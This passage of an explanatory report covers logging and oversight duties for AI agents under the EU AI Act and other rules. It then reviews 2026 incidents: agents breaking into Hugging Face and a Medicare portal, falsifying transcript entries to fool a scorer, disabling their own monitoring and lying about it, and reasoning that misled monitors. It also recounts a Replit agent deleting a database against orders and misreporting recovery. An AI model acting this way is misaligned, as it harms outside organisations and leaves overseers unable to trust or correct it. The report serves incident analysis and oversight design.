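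Under the draft guidelines, the Commission will also treat an agent as high-risk if the vendor's sales material presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft assesses connected agents as a whole, and that human oversight doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidelines aren't binding, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of 2026.

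The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents' models, prompts and tools change often, so this exemption may not last long. The refund agent already has one duty under the Act. Since August 2026, transparency rules have required that people who interact with an agent be able to tell that they are dealing with AI.

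### What must high-risk agents record?

Five articles of the Act matter most for records and oversight:

- **Article 12** covers logging. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.
- **Article 13** covers instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must tell deployers how accurate the system is, what its limits are and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs.
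- **Article 14** covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.
- **Article 19** covers providers' logs. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.
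- **Article 26** covers deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for logs under the deployer's control. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs.

Article 26 also sets out whom the company must inform. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system in an Annex III category makes or helps make decisions about them.

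Article 12 gives a detailed list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. For those systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article for other high-risk systems, because they miss how people delegated work and exercised oversight. Article 12 doesn't clearly support this, since it requires reviewers' names only for remote biometric identification. Still, it makes sense for a company to record what reviewers saw and decided, because it would otherwise find it hard to show that its oversight worked.

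The words "under their control" are a weakness for companies that buy agents. If the platform company holds a hiring agent's logs, the employer's duty to keep logs doesn't cover them, and the employer depends on the platform to produce them. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that a system often outlasts the contract under which someone else keeps its logs. The 2026 amendments help a little. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the company that supplies the model, must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The amendments also made it possible to fine companies that breach this duty. The agreement doesn't give the employer direct access to the model's reasoning.

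Six months can also be too short. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, a company that kept records for only the minimum period may have nothing to examine.

### Rules in finance and outside the EU

Financial firms often face stricter record-keeping rules. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, they must keep the logs of high-risk AI systems with the documents that EU financial law already requires. They can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

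In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers, to keep many records for three or six years, depending on the type. They can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped audit trail that lets them recreate a record after someone changes or deletes it. The rule covers particular kinds of record, such as order tickets and business messages, whatever software produced them. It doesn't necessarily cover every document an agent read before it placed an order.

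Singapore announced a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it in May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026). The framework is voluntary and covers agents a company buys as well as those it builds. But organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*), so a retailer that ignores the framework is still responsible for the refunds its agent makes.

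The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois bind large model developers, not ordinary companies that deploy agents.

### Full logs and personal data

The records most useful to engineers can contain a lot of information about customers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the refund agent, whether or not the agent is high-risk. It requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that the AI Act applies alongside the GDPR and several other laws.

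The AI Act doesn't override data protection law. Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, and both specifically mention data protection. The retailer can't use the six-month rule to justify keeping the refund agent's logs, because the rule doesn't apply to that agent. The retailer needs its own reason, such as handling disputes, and a retention period that fits that reason.

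Deleting entries normally breaks a hash chain. aiAuthZ avoids this by storing sensitive content separately from the facts of each decision. The chain covers the decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent made a payment.

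*aiAuthZ* concludes that a company can erase data and still keep an unbroken audit history. The chain does stay unbroken, but the remaining entries may still be personal data if they include a customer or order number that the retailer can link to a person. The company also can no longer replay the run, because the customer's message is gone.

For the refund fault, the need to keep evidence only partly conflicts with the need to delete personal data. The most useful evidence is the text of the old policy, which contains no personal data, so the retailer can keep it indefinitely. It could keep the short audit record for as long as a customer can dispute a refund, and delete customers' messages after a few months unless a complaint or investigation is open. This approach would work less well for an agent that screens job applicants, because an applicant's CV is both the most sensitive part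 of the record and the main evidence of why the agent rejected them.

### Does documentation make an agent safer?

A company can satisfy an auditor and still run an unsafe agent. It could have a signed log, a written oversight policy and a named supervisor while its agent pays forbidden refunds every day. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that cite an organization chart as proof of human oversight. Another IAPP article, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes a similar complaint that too many people see oversight as "a panacea". The approval experiments support this concern, because when most testers accept a clearly dangerous command, a record of their approval shows little more than that somebody clicked a button.

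IAPP asks for more specific evidence: who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what triggers their intervention, how they escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A company can honestly produce the last of these only if someone has dealt with abnormal behaviour or at least tested the procedure.

Records can also prevent harm if the company has to complete them before it acts. Suppose the retailer's payment service requires the "policy in force" field before it pays a refund, and compares the order with that policy. It will then block the $480 refund. If the retailer instead fills in the field the next morning, the audit record will be complete, but the money will already have been paid.

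An auditor can tell which kind of record a company has by starting from the payments rather than the log. They could pick 20 refunds from the payment firm's statement and ask the retailer for the audit record and policy text behind each one. A missing record would reveal an omission that no hash chain can detect, and a refund that broke the policy in force at the time would show that the company had documented the payment without checking it.

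## What have real incidents shown about the records agents leave?

An auditor who starts from the payment firm's statement can find refunds missing from the retailer's log. OpenAI traced its most serious agent incident in a similar way, by comparing its own records with those of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. It found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

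### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked in isolation left each other messages, reached the internet and broke into outside systems while looking for ways to pass the test. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, and most used a research model the company didn't intend to release.

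OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
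| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | They rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

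Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert belongs to the second group, because the responders had correctly identified its source.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These details showed that the two companies were investigating the same event. Hugging Face's account of the attack includes more than 17,000 logged actions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

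### What could investigators reconstruct?

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

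With this record, the researchers could follow a discovery from the agent that made it to the hundreds that used it. But the record also had serious gaps:

- **Times.** Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, which an ordinary trace would include. The researchers had to estimate them.
- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.
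- **False entries.** In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had made the recorded command differ from the one that ran.

The false entries Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents wrote them to fool an automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read their transcripts. The researchers couldn't rule out subtler changes they had missed. Signing the log would not have prevented the false entries, but an independent record of the commands that ran could have exposed them.

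The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, chosen because the agents in them had used the message board. The researchers substantially revised their report as they received more data.

Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the researchers used about $400,000 of API credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it made errors the researchers didn't catch for some time. They noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it.

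### Why did the agents attack?

In its post, OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 percent as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers didn't check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI also describes agents that kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

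The difference could affect how a company fixes the problem. It can keep the answers somewhere safer if agents want them, but if agents are trying to get credit for a task they can't do, it would help more to let them report that the task is impossible. OpenAI's figures support letting agents report impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible.

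At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but the transcripts don't show what it was. The attack therefore lost much of its strength, apparently by luck, before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### Would a monitor have caught it?

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because some agents openly discussed whether they were breaking the rules, including one that wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized."

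OpenAI made this estimate in retrospect, however, after using the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting a problem in one run is different from producing usable alerts across millions of runs. When bad runs are rare, most alerts can be false. Davies and Bearman add that the safeguard works only while models' reasoning remains monitorable.

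Alerts also help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, staff received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter more than the monitor itself, because staff no longer need to be sure that something is wrong before they stop a run. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

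### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending, so this incident did not begin with an instruction to attack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

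- **19 June:** The agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
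- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response. But part of the delay occurred within the government, where the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

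OpenAI's records were detailed enough for it to describe the agent's actions almost three months later. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI also explained that one of its own models had used the flaw to read internal files. OpenAI handled the notification less well, sending the email late and to a public inbox.

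It is less clear why the agent did this. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, so it may simply have persisted with a task it couldn't complete by permitted means. Its actions alone can't show whether it recognized that the data was off limits.

The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies. It also strengthened the government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

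### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

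OpenAI could tell the denial was false because it had evidence besides the agent's answer. But the same log entries could come from an agent that misread its instructions, one that removed anything slowing its work, or one that wanted to avoid scrutiny. Replays could help distinguish these explanations. If the agents left the monitoring alone whenever the instructions explicitly excluded it, a misreading would become a more likely explanation. Explaining the false denial would require a separate test.

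A retailer could face a minor version of this problem if it asked the refund agent to speed up a slow queue and the agent turned off trace recording. The retailer can prevent this by denying the agent permission to change its own monitoring.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests for similar behaviour (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

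The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

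The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation in three ways:

1. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, without the earlier context. They judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly did so for about 1 percent of its actions.
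2. It restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the environment was real. The share of continuations in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent.
3. It added a statement that the model was definitely on the public internet. No continuation then used the original route, although 22 percent looked for a simulated way to do the upload.

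If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. This conclusion is much better supported than the July explanation because, like the replays of the refund run, it rests on changing the evidence and observing what the model did.

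The model's beliefs still seem to have mattered, since the definite statement stopped the original plan. Anthropic restarted the model partway through its run, so some of its later behaviour may have continued from earlier behaviour. Anthropic used language models to grade the results, found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, and has examined the January incident only briefly.

Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to hide evidence of their actions, but the models may not have been fully open about their doubts. When told in a follow-up question that its answer would stay private, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

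The Mythos 5 case also shows that an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor, although many of OpenAI's agents discussed their rule-breaking openly. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor therefore needs some facts that don't come from the agent, such as whether a network address is public. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

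Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour and stricter requirements for outside testing partners. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR access to investigate independently, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

### A deleted database at a small company

Companies other than AI developers have such problems too. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. When he asked, the agent wrote that it had deleted the database and that it had "panicked".

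The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. That claim was easy to check, but no one can use a log to confirm the agent's explanation that it "panicked." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, a fix that works whatever the agent's reason was.

### How do the cases compare?

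| Incident | Time to detection | Record | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out after 2 days. OpenAI made the connection after 9 | Very detailed, but with no times for individual actions, some missing activity and some false entries | Good on how the agents worked together, less certain on their main motive |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, and 84 for Services Australia | Good enough to list what the agent read and created | Weak on why it went beyond public data |
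| OpenAI's monitoring cases | Unclear | Good enough to disprove the denial | None that satisfied OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | About 3 months for the April case and 7 for the January case | Full transcripts with reasoning | Good for Mythos 5 after experiments, but with no cause found in training |
| Replit | Within about a day | Chat history, and a database that could be restored | Mainly the agent's own account |

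OpenAI and Anthropic had the evidence in storage for weeks or months before anyone looked for it, so missing records did not cause their long delays. The people who noticed quickly, at Hugging Face and SaaStr, were the ones harmed. A customer who receives a forbidden refund has no reason to complain, so the retailer can't rely on complaints and needs to search its traces on a schedule.

A more complete record didn't always produce a better explanation, either. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had the agents' raw reasoning but still couldn't be sure of the agents' main motive. In July, Anthropic drew the wrong conclusion from a full transcript, and its explanation improved when it ran experiments.

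These incidents are a selected sample, and the companies involved wrote most of the accounts. Even in the independent investigation, OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals. Most of the cases come from AI developers' internal tests, where models ran without the usual safeguards and investigators could read their full reasoning. An ordinary company that rents its agent would usually face less dangerous behaviour but have a much poorer record. The detection times also probably understate how long detection takes, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually found.
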